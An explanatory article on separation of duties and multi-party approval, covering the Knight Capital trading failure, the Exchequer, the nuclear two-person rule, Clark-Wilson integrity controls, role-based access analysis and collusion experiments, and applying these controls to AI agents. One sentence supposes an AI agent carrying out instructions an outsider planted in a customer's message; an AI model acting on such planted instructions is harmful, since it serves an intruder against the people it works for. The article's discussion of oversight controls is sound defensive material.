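# Separation of duties and multi-party sign-off in the oversight of automated systems

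## What separation of duties and multi-party sign-off are for

Separation of duties means dividing a task among people so that no one person can complete it, or both complete and conceal it. Multi-party approval, also called sign-off, requires at least k people from a pool of n to agree to an action. Banks, hospitals, armed forces and software companies use these controls for actions that could cause serious harm or are hard to undo. Some now apply them to actions that machines propose, including AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things such as run commands, edit code or send payments.

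### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs made share trades that nobody had asked for. The trading continued for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

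The program was an order router, which took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's staff moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was full, and nobody retested the function. In 2012 Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

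The new code had to go onto eight servers. Knight copied it across in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it never stopped. The router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders.

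From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails with the error text "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior people saw a huge position building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and it was not linked to the router, so it could not halt the orders. While the router was still trading, technology staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started up on those as well.

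Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the firm merged with Getco, a rival that had helped rescue it.

A single point of failure is one person, component or credential whose failure alone is enough to cause the harm. The technician was one, given Knight's other weaknesses. The SEC also faulted the firm for leaving dead code on live servers, breaking that code's counter and setting no automatic cap on the firm's total exposure. The dead code, Power Peg, had sat unused in the router for nine years without causing a loss, but with those weaknesses in place, one forgotten copy was enough to cause the harm. In the SEC (2013) announcement of the $12 million penalty, Daniel Hawke, who led the regulator's market abuse unit, described how to look for such points by asking, for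 each component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. But the check would have worked only if the second person looked at all eight servers. A colleague who just read the new code, or asked the technician whether the copying was finished, would have found nothing wrong.

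### Human in the loop, separation of duties, multi-party approval

With a human in the loop, an automated system's action waits for a person's decision before it takes effect. Knight had people watching, but they were not in the loop, because none of the router's orders waited for them. People could hardly have approved each order, since 4 million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second. But there were several days in which a person could have decided whether the deployment was complete. For a system this fast, people should approve changes to the system, and automatic limits have to constrain what it does after that.

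If Knight had required one supervisor to approve every deployment, a human would have been in the loop, and the technician's slip alone would not have been enough to cause the failure. But the supervisor can still be a single point of failure. If the technician, or an AI agent doing the same job, makes mistakes regularly, a single lapse by the supervisor will let a mistake through. A dishonest supervisor is worse, because someone who can both tell an agent what to request and approve the request can act alone, and so can anyone who steals the supervisor's password.

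Separation of duties addresses the second of these problems by giving steps that are dangerous in combination to different people. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. Multi-party approval requires more than one person to approve the same step. When k = 2, it is called dual authorisation or, in finance, the four-eyes principle. An organisation can have either without the other. Two managers may have to sign every payment while the same two keep the ledger, or a payment may pass through three departments but need only one person's approval.

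Because k counts people, an AI agent's request plus one engineer's agreement amounts to one approval. The people must also be able to judge what they are approving. Under NIST's *dual authorization* entry, in the same glossary, each of the two must be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand.

### The five steps of a controlled change

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent maintains an online shop's customer database. It finds 12,000 pairs of customer records with matching e-mail addresses, treats them as duplicates, and proposes to merge each pair and delete the older record. Under a controlled process, the change goes through five steps.

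1. The agent proposes the change. It files a request with the exact command, the number of records affected, the reason, and a way to undo the merge. This makes it the requester. Anyone may hold this step, including a program, because a proposal alters nothing.
2. Two engineers from a pool of five approve it. An approver must be someone other than the requester and must know the database well enough to refuse. The engineer who told the agent to clean up duplicates does not qualify, since that engineer would be on both sides of the request.
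3. A deployment service executes the command. The service holds the password to the live database, and neither the agent nor the approvers do. It runs the text that the engineers approved and rejects any other, so the agent cannot obtain agreement to one command and run a different one. A person could hold this step under the same restriction.
4. The system records what ran, when, and on whose approval. The log has to be out of reach of everyone who proposes, approves or executes.
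5. An auditor from outside the team later compares the log with the approvals, looking for changes that ran without agreement or did something other than what the request described. The auditor should hold none of the other four steps.

Official guidance follows much the same sequence. Under *CM-3 Configuration Change Control*, an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, an organisation reviews each proposed change, approves or disapproves it, documents the decision, implements approved changes, keeps the records, and monitors the activity afterwards. Elsewhere in the catalogue, NIST advises against having the same staff administer both access permissions and the audit function. A person with both jobs could grant a permission, use it, and delete the record of its use.

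Knight's mistake came in the third step, when copying the new code. The decision to install the code may have been sound, and a second signature on that decision would not have prevented the error. NIST addresses this in its advice on dual authorisation for system changes, where it asks for two people with the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. That check is separate from approving the plan, and a team can approve a plan carefully without anyone confirming that it was carried out.

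### Error, fraud and stolen credentials

The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a standard for state agencies, says that a user who wants to commit fraud has to collude with at least one other user, and that a second person reduces errors. These controls also guard against outside intruders who have obtained an insider's login or are coercing an insider. NIST described dual authorisation as a defence against insider threats in its 2020 catalogue, then extended that to "adversaries who have obtained credentials" in the September 2025 draft of a companion standard. NIST published the final version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, in May 2026.

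Each of the three would look different to the shop's approvers.

The agent's request already contains an honest error. Some of those 12,000 pairs are couples who share an e-mail address, and the merge would wipe out one partner's account. The request is tidy and the reason is plausible, so to catch the problem an approver has to open some of the pairs and consider whether both accounts belong to the same person. A third or fourth signature from people who read the same summary would add little.

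Now suppose one of the engineers is a thief who wants refunds for dormant customers to go to a private bank account. This engineer knows what the approvers look at and can hide the change in a long routine request. The shop is protected because the engineer can neither approve the request nor edit the log, and so needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Two friends who always approve each other's work badly weaken the control, so NIST suggests rotating approval duty.

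Multi-party sign-off also guards against an outsider who has stolen an engineer's password. The software cannot tell the thief from the engineer because the password is genuine, but the thief has only one login and the rule requires approval from others. A request made at three in the morning will get no approval. During the day, an approver can telephone the engineer, who will say they did not make the request. The call does not help if the engineer is being coerced, because an engineer under threat will confirm the request. Protection then depends on a second approver whom the coercer cannot reach. An AI agent that follows instructions an outsider has planted in a customer's message is a similar case, since it has a valid login but is carrying out someone else's wishes.

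A control can therefore be good against one of these and poor against another. An approver who knows little about databases may still stop the thief, because they only need to check whether the colleague really made the request. The same approver will not catch the merged couples. The double-check that the SEC had in mind for Knight was a written procedure, and a conscientious colleague following it would probably have noticed the eighth server. But an intruder with the technician's login will not follow a written procedure, and only software that refuses unapproved deployments would obstruct them.

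Nine people signed documents for Knight's annual compliance certification, but the certificate still contained an error. The SEC's market access rule required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with it. The certificate signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that the chief executive did not notice the error, and that the underlying report, with sub-certifications from eight senior employees, contained a similar one. All of them believed that the firm was in compliance.

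### How to describe what a reviewer does

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that the reviewer stops; the rest are misses. A false block is a sound action that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Suppose the shop's agent files 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do damage. An engineer refuses 15 of the 20, a catch rate of 75%, and also refuses 49 of the 980 sound requests, or 5%. About three in four of the engineer's 64 refusals are therefore mistaken, and colleagues who see this will start pressing for fewer refusals. A catch rate means little without the number of false blocks, since a reviewer can catch everything by refusing everything. A catch rate also applies only to a particular kind of harm. The approver who knows no databases might have a high catch rate for stolen logins and a rate near zero for bad merges.

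A check is independent if the reviewer makes it without seeing the first person's or the machine's answer, and primed if the reviewer sees that answer first. For the database, an independent reviewer would draw a hundred of the pairs without the agent's verdict, decide which were true duplicates, and only then compare the results with the agent's. A primed reviewer would read the agent's list with its explanation attached. Primed checks are quicker, and most approval screens allow only that kind, but they allow automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other available information. Having several approvers encourages social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task than on the same task done alone. Either can produce dependence, where a miss by one reviewer makes a miss by the next more likely.

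Software checks can also lack independence. NIST counts two content filters on the same channel as independent only if they use different code bases and supporting libraries, as with image filters built on different vendors' libraries. By that standard, two AI reviewers running on the same model would not be independent.

Approval also takes time, even when every decision is right. NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where public safety may need an immediate response. It also provides for an emergency override, which lets people act without the normal approvals in a crisis and is usually logged and reviewed afterwards. Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading, and its staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. A rule requiring a second signature before anyone could switch it off would have made the losses worse. Removing the new code from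 the seven good servers, however, was a hurried change to a live system, and a second person might have asked what those servers would run instead.

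## The origins of separation of duties in accounting, nuclear weapons and computing

### Treasuries and company books

Jones (2008), in *Internal control, accountability and corporate governance*, found that most of today's internal controls already existed in medieval England. Internal controls are the arrangements an organisation uses to protect its assets and keep its records accurate, and separation of duties is one of them. Jones looked particularly at the Exchequer, the treasury of the English kings, in the twelfth century.

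In a treatise written between about 1178 and 1188, translated as Fordham's *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, a senior official of the Exchequer described its routine. Two knights carried the keys to the treasure chests, and each chest had two locks that took different keys. A strap around the chest also bore the treasurer's seal, so neither knight could get at the silver "except by common consent". A clerk wrote down how much money came in, from whom and why. To pay money out, the officials needed a writ from the king or an order from the barons of the Exchequer.

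Other rules dealt with honest miscounting. The knights weighed the counted coins in batches of a hundred shillings. If a batch seemed short, the coins went back into the heap for a fresh count, and nobody made up the difference by calculation. Anyone collecting a payment had to count it before leaving, because the officials would not listen to complaints afterwards. The treatise describes its author's own office, so it is better evidence of how the system was meant to work than of how people behaved.

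According to the Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland, an online archive, an investigation in the late thirteenth century found that the treasurer of the king's Irish exchequer in Dublin had stolen more than £12,000. The exchequer's total income at the time was about £3,000 a year. Afterwards the treasurer still held the money, but his accounts had to be sent to London, where the king's clerks audited them.

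Claims of much older examples rest on thinner evidence. Anderson (1976), in *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development*, described a division of duties in ancient Rome, where the Senate controlled revenue and spending, the censors ordered payments and the quaestors handled the cash. Anderson was a practising accountant commenting on a paper he had received the day before, and he cited no source for the Roman arrangement. He thought control of government funds had shaped the early practice more than commerce had, though he acknowledged that public records may just survive better.

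By the end of the sixteenth century, a teller at the English Exchequer paid out money on an order from the auditor, who acted on a warrant from the Treasurer, whose authority came from the Crown. The National Archives' *Records of the Exchequer of Receipt and successors* describes how the real payments moved to the Bank of England during the eighteenth century while the Exchequer kept up its routine. Revenue officials handed cancelled banknotes to a Bank clerk who sat at the Exchequer, and the tellers credited the officials as though they had brought in cash. The staff continued to operate these controls for decades, although the money was held elsewhere, until Parliament abolished the old office in 1834.

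Auditors now usually separate three duties, which the University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties* lists as custody of assets, authorisation of transactions, and recording. A clerk who receives customers' cheques and also keeps the ledger can steal a cheque and write off the customer's debt as uncollectable, and the books will still balance. If a colleague keeps the ledger, the debt stays open, and the customer will protest when a reminder arrives. Combining authorisation with custody is just as risky, since a manager who can both approve and issue payments can pay a supplier that does not exist.

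In the twentieth century these arrangements also became important to outside auditors. Companies had become too large and complex for anyone to test every transaction at a reasonable cost, and the Second World War left audit firms short of staff (Hay, 1993, *Internal control*). Auditors began to test a sample of transactions and to rely on the company's own controls for the rest.

The 1938 scandal at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, showed how badly that reliance could go wrong. The company's president had invented about $19 million of stock and customer debts. Two of his brothers worked there under false names and a third ran a sham trading agent, so paperwork from seemingly unconnected people matched. Partly in response, the American accountants' institute adopted a standard in 1948 that required auditors to study and evaluate a client's internal control. In 1949 it defined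 the term broadly, to include efficiency and compliance with company policy as well as the protection of assets. Critics feared that this definition would increase auditors' legal liability, and in 1958 the institute narrowed what auditors had to examine to accounting controls.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

Auditors can find a theft after it has happened, and the company may recover some of the money, but a control on a nuclear weapon has to work before any misuse occurs. The US armed forces therefore forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, or with certain components and codes that control one. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the applicable safety and security rules and understand the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. NIST's definition of dual authorisation closely follows the military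 wording.

Both people also have to qualify under the Personnel Reliability Program, through which the armed forces screen people who work with nuclear weapons and continue to monitor them for medical, psychological and disciplinary problems. Requiring two people guards against failures in this screening.

To launch Minuteman nuclear missiles, two officers in a launch centre have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. A launch normally also requires two officers in a second centre to do the same, so it takes four people.

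No such rule applies to the president's decision to launch. The president may consult the defence secretary and military commanders but needs nobody's agreement. The codes the president carries prove that the order comes from the president, and the officers who receive it check that it is authentic. They can refuse an order they believe is illegal, but nobody has a formal vote on whether it is wise. The two-person rule therefore protects against a rogue officer or a thief, but not against a president who is mistaken or unwell. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

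One argument for leaving the decision with one person is speed. A missile fired from a submarine might arrive within 15 minutes, and a second approver might be dead or out of reach. In *Patterns of Integrity*, an essay on how institutions limit the abuse of power, Szabo calls separation of duties a strategy of "required conspiracy". He argues that it suits functions where abuse would do much more harm than an occasional failure to act, because dividing a function among several parties makes it slower and less likely to happen at all. Nuclear planners wanted to avoid both an unauthorised launch and a failure to respond to an attack, so they could not just keep adding approvers. The political scientist Scott Sagan has also warned that extra safeguards can create new dangers.

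On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of North American air defence displayed a large Soviet missile attack that was not happening, because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers had an independent check in the data straight from the warning satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The two-person rule would not have helped, because two officers looking at the same screen would have seen the same attack.

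### Two keys in a computer

By the 1970s many people were sharing the same computers, and designers had to decide who could do what on them. In 1973 the British computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that a protection mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this "separation of privilege" and made it one of eight design principles. If different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Their examples from outside computing were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

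The paper's glossary also defines a "prescript", an early concept similar to the human in the loop. A prescript is a rule that someone must follow before getting access to an object, which creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. It was meant to discourage the person asking from abusing the access, and the judgment of a program making such a request was not yet a concern.

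In April 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computer security. They thought the field was working on the wrong problem for most of its users. The US Defense Department had published criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, and research had concentrated on keeping secret information from people without clearance. A business has secrets too, but its main concern is integrity, which means keeping its records of stock, debts and payments correct.

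Controls on secrecy do not protect the integrity of data. An employee authorised to read the payments file may still enter a false payment in it. Clark and Wilson therefore argued that businesses needed different mechanisms, and proposed two that were familiar from bookkeeping. One was the well-formed transaction, a program that changes data only in ways that keep it consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by recording each amount in two accounts. The other was separation of duty, backed by a log for auditors.

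Clark and Wilson needed separation of duties as well as well-formed transactions, because records can be consistent and still false. If an employee invents a delivery of office chairs, a well-formed transaction will still add the chairs to the stock and the invoice to the debts. So Clark and Wilson had one person request the goods, another place the order, a third confirm that they arrived and a fourth authorise payment. The third person could discover the false delivery by checking the warehouse. Their most basic rule applied the same thinking to software by barring anyone who could create a program for changing the data from running it.

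The paper drew enough attention that 38 researchers, system designers and security managers met for three days that October at Bentley College in Massachusetts to test it. Some participants hoped to turn the model into official criteria, and others wanted to "demythologize" it. They mostly agreed that it was compatible with the Orange Book, which dealt with the operating system, while Clark and Wilson dealt with the applications running on it. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprinted the paper along with the working groups' findings and a reply from Clark and Wilson.

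In that reply, Clark and Wilson wrote that separation of duty was effective at detecting both errors and fraud, but was probably the least well understood part of their model. They thought the most primitive form was to have two people perform the same operation. They preferred to divide the task among people with conflicting motives, as when a buyer wants goods quickly and a storekeeper must answer for anything missing. A computer cannot work out who has which motives, so a person has to judge whether the separation is good enough.

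They also saw a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys had not solved. "It is people who commit fraud, not processes or principals," they wrote. A principal is an identity registered on the system, such as a user account. Someone with two accounts could request a payment from one and approve it from the other. The only remedy they could find was to separate duties further, by requiring two people to register a new user.

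Another limit is that the model works best when the records can be compared with something outside the computer, such as chairs in a warehouse. Clark and Wilson noted that a forecast of the weather or of an election cannot be checked this way until the event has happened. Many outputs of today's AI systems are predictions of this kind, and a second person who reviews one can check only the reasoning and the input data.

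The workshop's participants regarded people as the unreliable part of the system. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who summarised the discussions, described computer systems as programmable in advance and highly predictable, unlike their users. Clark and Wilson hoped that automating more of the security work would make correctness depend less on human judgment. Ten years later, Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, still said that the purpose of separation of duty was to discourage fraud. They reasoned that if fraud takes at least two people, each of them runs a greater risk of exposure. They also recalled Clark and Wilson's suggestion to pick the people for an operation at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together. The formal rules that researchers built on this work specify which roles one person may hold.

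### Laws and standards

By then, US law had required internal controls for a decade. According to Hay, investigations that began with the Watergate scandal found that more than 400 companies had made questionable or illegal payments totalling over $300 million. Some had paid bribes from funds that did not appear in their accounts. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which banned bribery of foreign officials and required companies with registered securities to keep accurate books and maintain a system of internal accounting controls.

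*Changing Definitions of Internal Control and Information Systems Integrity* (Moeller, 1997) reports that Congress copied the accountants' own definition of those controls word for word. Employees must carry out transactions only as management has authorised, record them properly, and have access to assets only with management's permission. Someone must also periodically compare the recorded assets with what the company actually has. Although these provisions do not mention separation of duties, a company can hardly meet them if one person handles authorisation, recording and custody. The law requires only "reasonable assurances" because controlling every transaction completely would cost more than it was worth.

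The 1977 Act made management responsible for the controls but left open who would control management. A national commission on fraudulent financial reporting observed in 1987 that some frauds involved transactions under management's direct control, outside the system of accounting controls. In a later and much larger case, finance executives at WorldCom, a telephone company, had staff record billions of dollars of everyday costs as investments. Different people entered and approved the figures, but they answered to the same executives.

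Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. The Act leaves companies and their auditors to decide which duties to separate. In practice, auditors ask who can approve an invoice and also who can change the accounting software.

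Moeller gives the classic rule that the person who opens the post should not bank the cheques, and notes that electronic payments had made it outdated. A program that receives a payment, credits the customer and updates the cash balance combines duties that used to belong to several clerks. A programmer who can alter it unobserved has more power than any of those clerks had. Clark and Wilson's rule against running one's own program was aimed at this problem.

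NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems, Special Publication 800-53, has separate controls for the two methods. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to keep apart, and to set access permissions to match. NIST says this addresses the potential for abuse of authorised privileges. Control AC-3(2), on dual authorisation, requires the system to refuse commands or actions chosen by the organisation until two authorised people have approved them. AC-5 is in NIST's standard sets of controls for systems where a breach would have moderate or high impact. AC-3(2) is in none of the standard sets, so an agency can meet them without requiring a second approval.

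The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a two-person rule to guard against machine errors. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a security camera with a database of photographs. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face lock.

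The Act's explanatory recitals make the requirement easier to meet. The two people may belong to the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. It can be enough for the system's log to record their separate verifications. Neither person has to study the camera image before seeing the software's suggestion, so the suggestion can influence both checks.

The two-person requirement also has a broad exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so much depends on each country's law. The rest of Article 14 still requires human oversight of these systems, but one person can provide it.

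Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments the EU adopted in 2026 postponed the obligations for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, organisations do not yet have to comply.

A second person was always used partly to catch mistakes, as when the Exchequer recounted coins. In the treasury, the missile silo and the purchasing department, the second person also deterred dishonesty, because a dishonest person had to find an accomplice and risk exposure. Face-recognition software cannot be deterred, so the two reviewers under Article 14(5) can only help by noticing that a match is wrong. Both can miss the error without colluding if the stranger in the database looks enough like the person on camera.

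## Dividing a task so that no one person can complete it

Most business software grants permissions through roles. A role is a named job, such as clerk or supervisor. An administrator attaches permissions to the role and then gives the role to people. To separate duties, the administrator also has to tell the system which roles conflict, and can do so in two ways. Static separation means that a person may never hold two conflicting roles. Dynamic separation means that a person may hold both, but may not use both on the same item, such as one invoice or one payment. If A and B are conflicting roles, the rules are:

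- Static: for every person p, not (p holds A and p holds B).
- Dynamic: for every person p and every item x, not (p acted as A on x and p acted as B on x).

The system can enforce the static rule with only a list of who holds which role, which it can check when the administrator assigns a role. The dynamic rule also requires a record of who has done what to each item, and the system must check that record at every step.

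### A payment voucher

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) shows how a system could record who performs each step of a task, using the example of an accounts office. A clerk prepares a voucher, a form requesting payment from a particular account, and a supervisor approves it. A different clerk must then issue the cheque, which also debits the account. All three people would have to collude to push a false payment through.

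A paper voucher shows its own history, because everyone who handles it can see the earlier signatures. A database usually stores that history separately from the current record, in an audit log. Sandhu proposed keeping the history in the voucher itself. Each voucher starts as a list of steps and the role required for each, and the system replaces the role with a person's name when that person completes the step.

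| Step | New voucher | After approval | After payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | any clerk | Tom | Tom |
| Approve | any supervisor | Dick | Dick |
| Issue | any clerk | any clerk | Harry |

If Tom tries to issue the cheque after Dick's approval, the system blocks him because his name is on the first line. Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

Requiring a different person for each step works for a voucher because it passes through a dozen steps at most. An account may have hundreds of debits and credits, and no office has enough clerks to use a different one each time. Sandhu therefore recorded only who opened and closed each account, and let its balance change only as a side effect of a step on a voucher. The system could also use that record to stop a clerk from approving payments on an account he had opened.

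### When the clerks are at lunch

Both clerks have gone to lunch, and Dick, the supervisor, wants to prepare an urgent voucher himself. He needs the clerk's role as well as his own. If the two roles conflict, holding both breaks the static rule, even if Dick never handles the same voucher twice. The dynamic rule lets him prepare voucher 41 as a clerk and approve voucher 42 as a supervisor, and stops him only if he tries to approve voucher 41. Sandhu thought supervisors should be able to take on a clerk's role without asking an administrator, but called this "extremely dangerous" in a system without a dynamic check.

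Dick may then be the only supervisor in the building, so nobody can approve voucher 41. He could cancel it and have a returning clerk start again. Sandhu also wanted the system to let the clerk take over responsibility for the first step without retyping anything, after which Dick could approve the voucher. This is convenient, but it protects the firm only if the clerk reads the voucher. Otherwise Dick has written and approved a payment alone, although the record shows two people.

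In the same year, Nash and Poland objected in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* that static rules do not fit the way firms work. In their example, a data entry clerk records an invoice, a purchasing officer verifies that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and a supervisor authorises payment. An idle purchasing officer will normally help enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify an especially complicated one. However, an officer never verifies an invoice they entered. Nash and Poland therefore proposed that a person may carry out a step on an item if they are authorised for that type of step and have carried out no other step on it.

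They also warned that if the rules stop work whenever a colleague is at lunch, staff will borrow each other's passwords. That is worse than no rule, because the log then falsely shows that two people took part. Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation was so difficult that any official standard should at most make it optional, but Nash and Poland reported that their own version was simple to build and worked well in practice. Each item carried a label with a space for every type of step, and the system filled in the user's name. If someone changed an invoice after an officer had verified it, the system could clear the officer's name so that the invoice had to be verified again.

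Their rule can also be too strict, because it forbids even a harmless second step. Simon and Zurko suggested a looser version, in which one person may take several steps on an item but never all of them. The static rule's advantage over all of these is that an auditor can check it by reading a list of role holders.

Software with "dynamic separation of duty" may not stop one person from completing a task alone. The American standard for role-based systems uses that name for a rule that nobody may have two conflicting roles active in the same session. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri pointed out in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that a user can get around this rule by logging in as a clerk to prepare a voucher, logging out, and logging in again as a supervisor to approve it.

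Static rules can also fail when a person's permissions change. For example, suppose Bob orders goods, and an administrator then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. To prevent this, the firm has to deal with Bob's open orders before it changes his permissions, or keep a history of each order.

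### What well-formed transactions add

Rules that divide a payment among several roles fail if someone can open the database and enter a payment directly. Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions, which are programs that keep records consistent, prevent this as long as people can change the data only through them.

The system also keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and it blocks any other combination. Under a static rule, the list can name roles instead of people. Nash and Poland noted that a dynamic rule needs individual names because it has to keep a particular person away from a particular invoice.

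Separation of duties determines who may take each step, and well-formed transactions limit what that person can do at that step. Harry may issue the cheque for Tom's voucher. If he could type in the amount, he could pay out ten times what Dick approved, and separating Dick's and Harry's duties would achieve little. A well-formed program prevents this by taking the amount from the approved voucher.

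### Checking that no small group can complete the task

The voucher has only three steps, but in a large firm with hundreds of overlapping roles, it is harder to tell whether some small group already has all the permissions a task needs. Li and colleagues consider a task that needs n permissions, in which the firm wants at least k people to be involved. They call the system safe if every group of k − 1 people lacks at least one of those permissions.

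Their example has four permissions: to order goods, record the invoice, confirm that the goods arrived, and authorise payment. The firm wants at least three people to be needed for all four, and at least two for ordering and payment. It has given out the roles as follows:

- Alice works in Warehouse and Finance, so she can confirm goods and authorise payment.
- Bob works in Accounting and Quality, so he can record invoices and, because the Quality role includes it, order goods.
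- Carl works in Engineering, so he can order goods.

Nobody can both order and pay, so the second requirement is met. The first is not met, because Alice and Bob together have all four permissions. If Alice gives up the Finance role and a fourth employee takes it, no two people can complete the task.

With three employees, anyone can check by hand whether a group smaller than the required number holds all the permissions for a task. In a firm of 1,000, requiring two people means checking 1,000 individuals, requiring three means checking 499,500 pairs, and requiring six means checking about 8 trillion groups of five. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. Naming one undersized group that holds all the permissions easily proves that a system is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm that a system is safe in every case.

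As a shortcut, firms usually declare certain roles mutually exclusive. In the example, the firm could forbid anyone from holding more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles. Three of the four permissions would then always belong to different people. The system can enforce this quickly because it only has to check a person's own roles when they receive a new one. But determining whether a set of exclusions guarantees the requirement is also coNP-complete, even when each exclusion covers only two roles and the aim is only to stop one person from completing the task alone. The answer can also change when an administrator adds a permission to a role, as presumably happened when the Quality role was given permission to order.

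The problem is often manageable in practice. Most firms want a task to require at least two people, and it is easy to check whether current permissions ensure this. Li and colleagues also showed how to turn the question about exclusions into a standard logic problem, which existing programs solve well in practice. But Tan and Ray (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, found that under mild assumptions the safety problem is coNP-complete for a newer model, next-generation access control. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but real examples of mutually exclusive attributes slowed it almost to its worst case.

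### Whether two people will collude

A system that makes sure two people take part cannot make sure that they are not working together. Nash and Poland described a device designed with this problem in mind, the RGL250, a hand-held unit that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in the payment, and two officers, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, each had to confirm it before the device would produce an eight-digit code to send with the instruction. Each day a manager activated one or two officers from each team, which made it harder for a pair to plan a fraud. Several thousand of the devices were in use, and auditors accepted them, although the clerks did not have to log in.

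Laboratory experiments suggest that the designers were right to worry. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants play a bribery game at the University of Munich. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units of play money, worth 5 cents each, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who accepted could do the briber a favour or just keep the money. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber, cost the official 4, and took 24 from outsiders, who were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors without Borders. An official who thought only of the current round would keep the bribe and do nothing, so a corrupt deal depended on trust, which the players could build over ten rounds with the same partners.

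In the four-eyes version, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they had a minute to exchange messages, and if they still disagreed, the less corrupt option took effect. Either official could therefore veto a deal. With a single official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. If two officials had each independently agreed to a quarter of deals, about 6% would have succeeded. Instead, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% in the more realistic version where they split it.

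Schikora's explanation is that two officials were better than one at recognizing that keeping the briber's trust was profitable, and that arguments about profit displaced concern for others in their messages. Bribers also offered more when the officials had to share the bribe, about 4.2 units on average instead of 3.2.

The experiment tests the veto well but deterrence poorly. The traditional argument for separating duties is that involving another person makes exposure more likely. In the experiment it did not, because the second official could not report the first and a fixed cost of 4 units stood in for any risk of punishment. The officials also stayed together for all ten rounds, which the RGL250's daily selection was meant to prevent.

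Other bribery experiments had less discouraging results. Applying the four-eyes rule to the briber's side instead made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. It is also unclear how much communication between the officials matters. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, found no significant difference between pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate and pairs who could not.

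People also cheat together when there is no briber. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), player A rolled a die in private and reported the number to player B, who then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, both players earned that number in euros, though the experimenters paid out for only one of the 20 rounds, picked at random. Honest pairs would match about 3.3 times in 20. According to Pacific Standard's *We are all dirty dirty liars*, the pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches. People who made both rolls themselves also reported too many matches, but fewer than the pairs. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the paired version and again found a lot of lying, though the effect was smaller.

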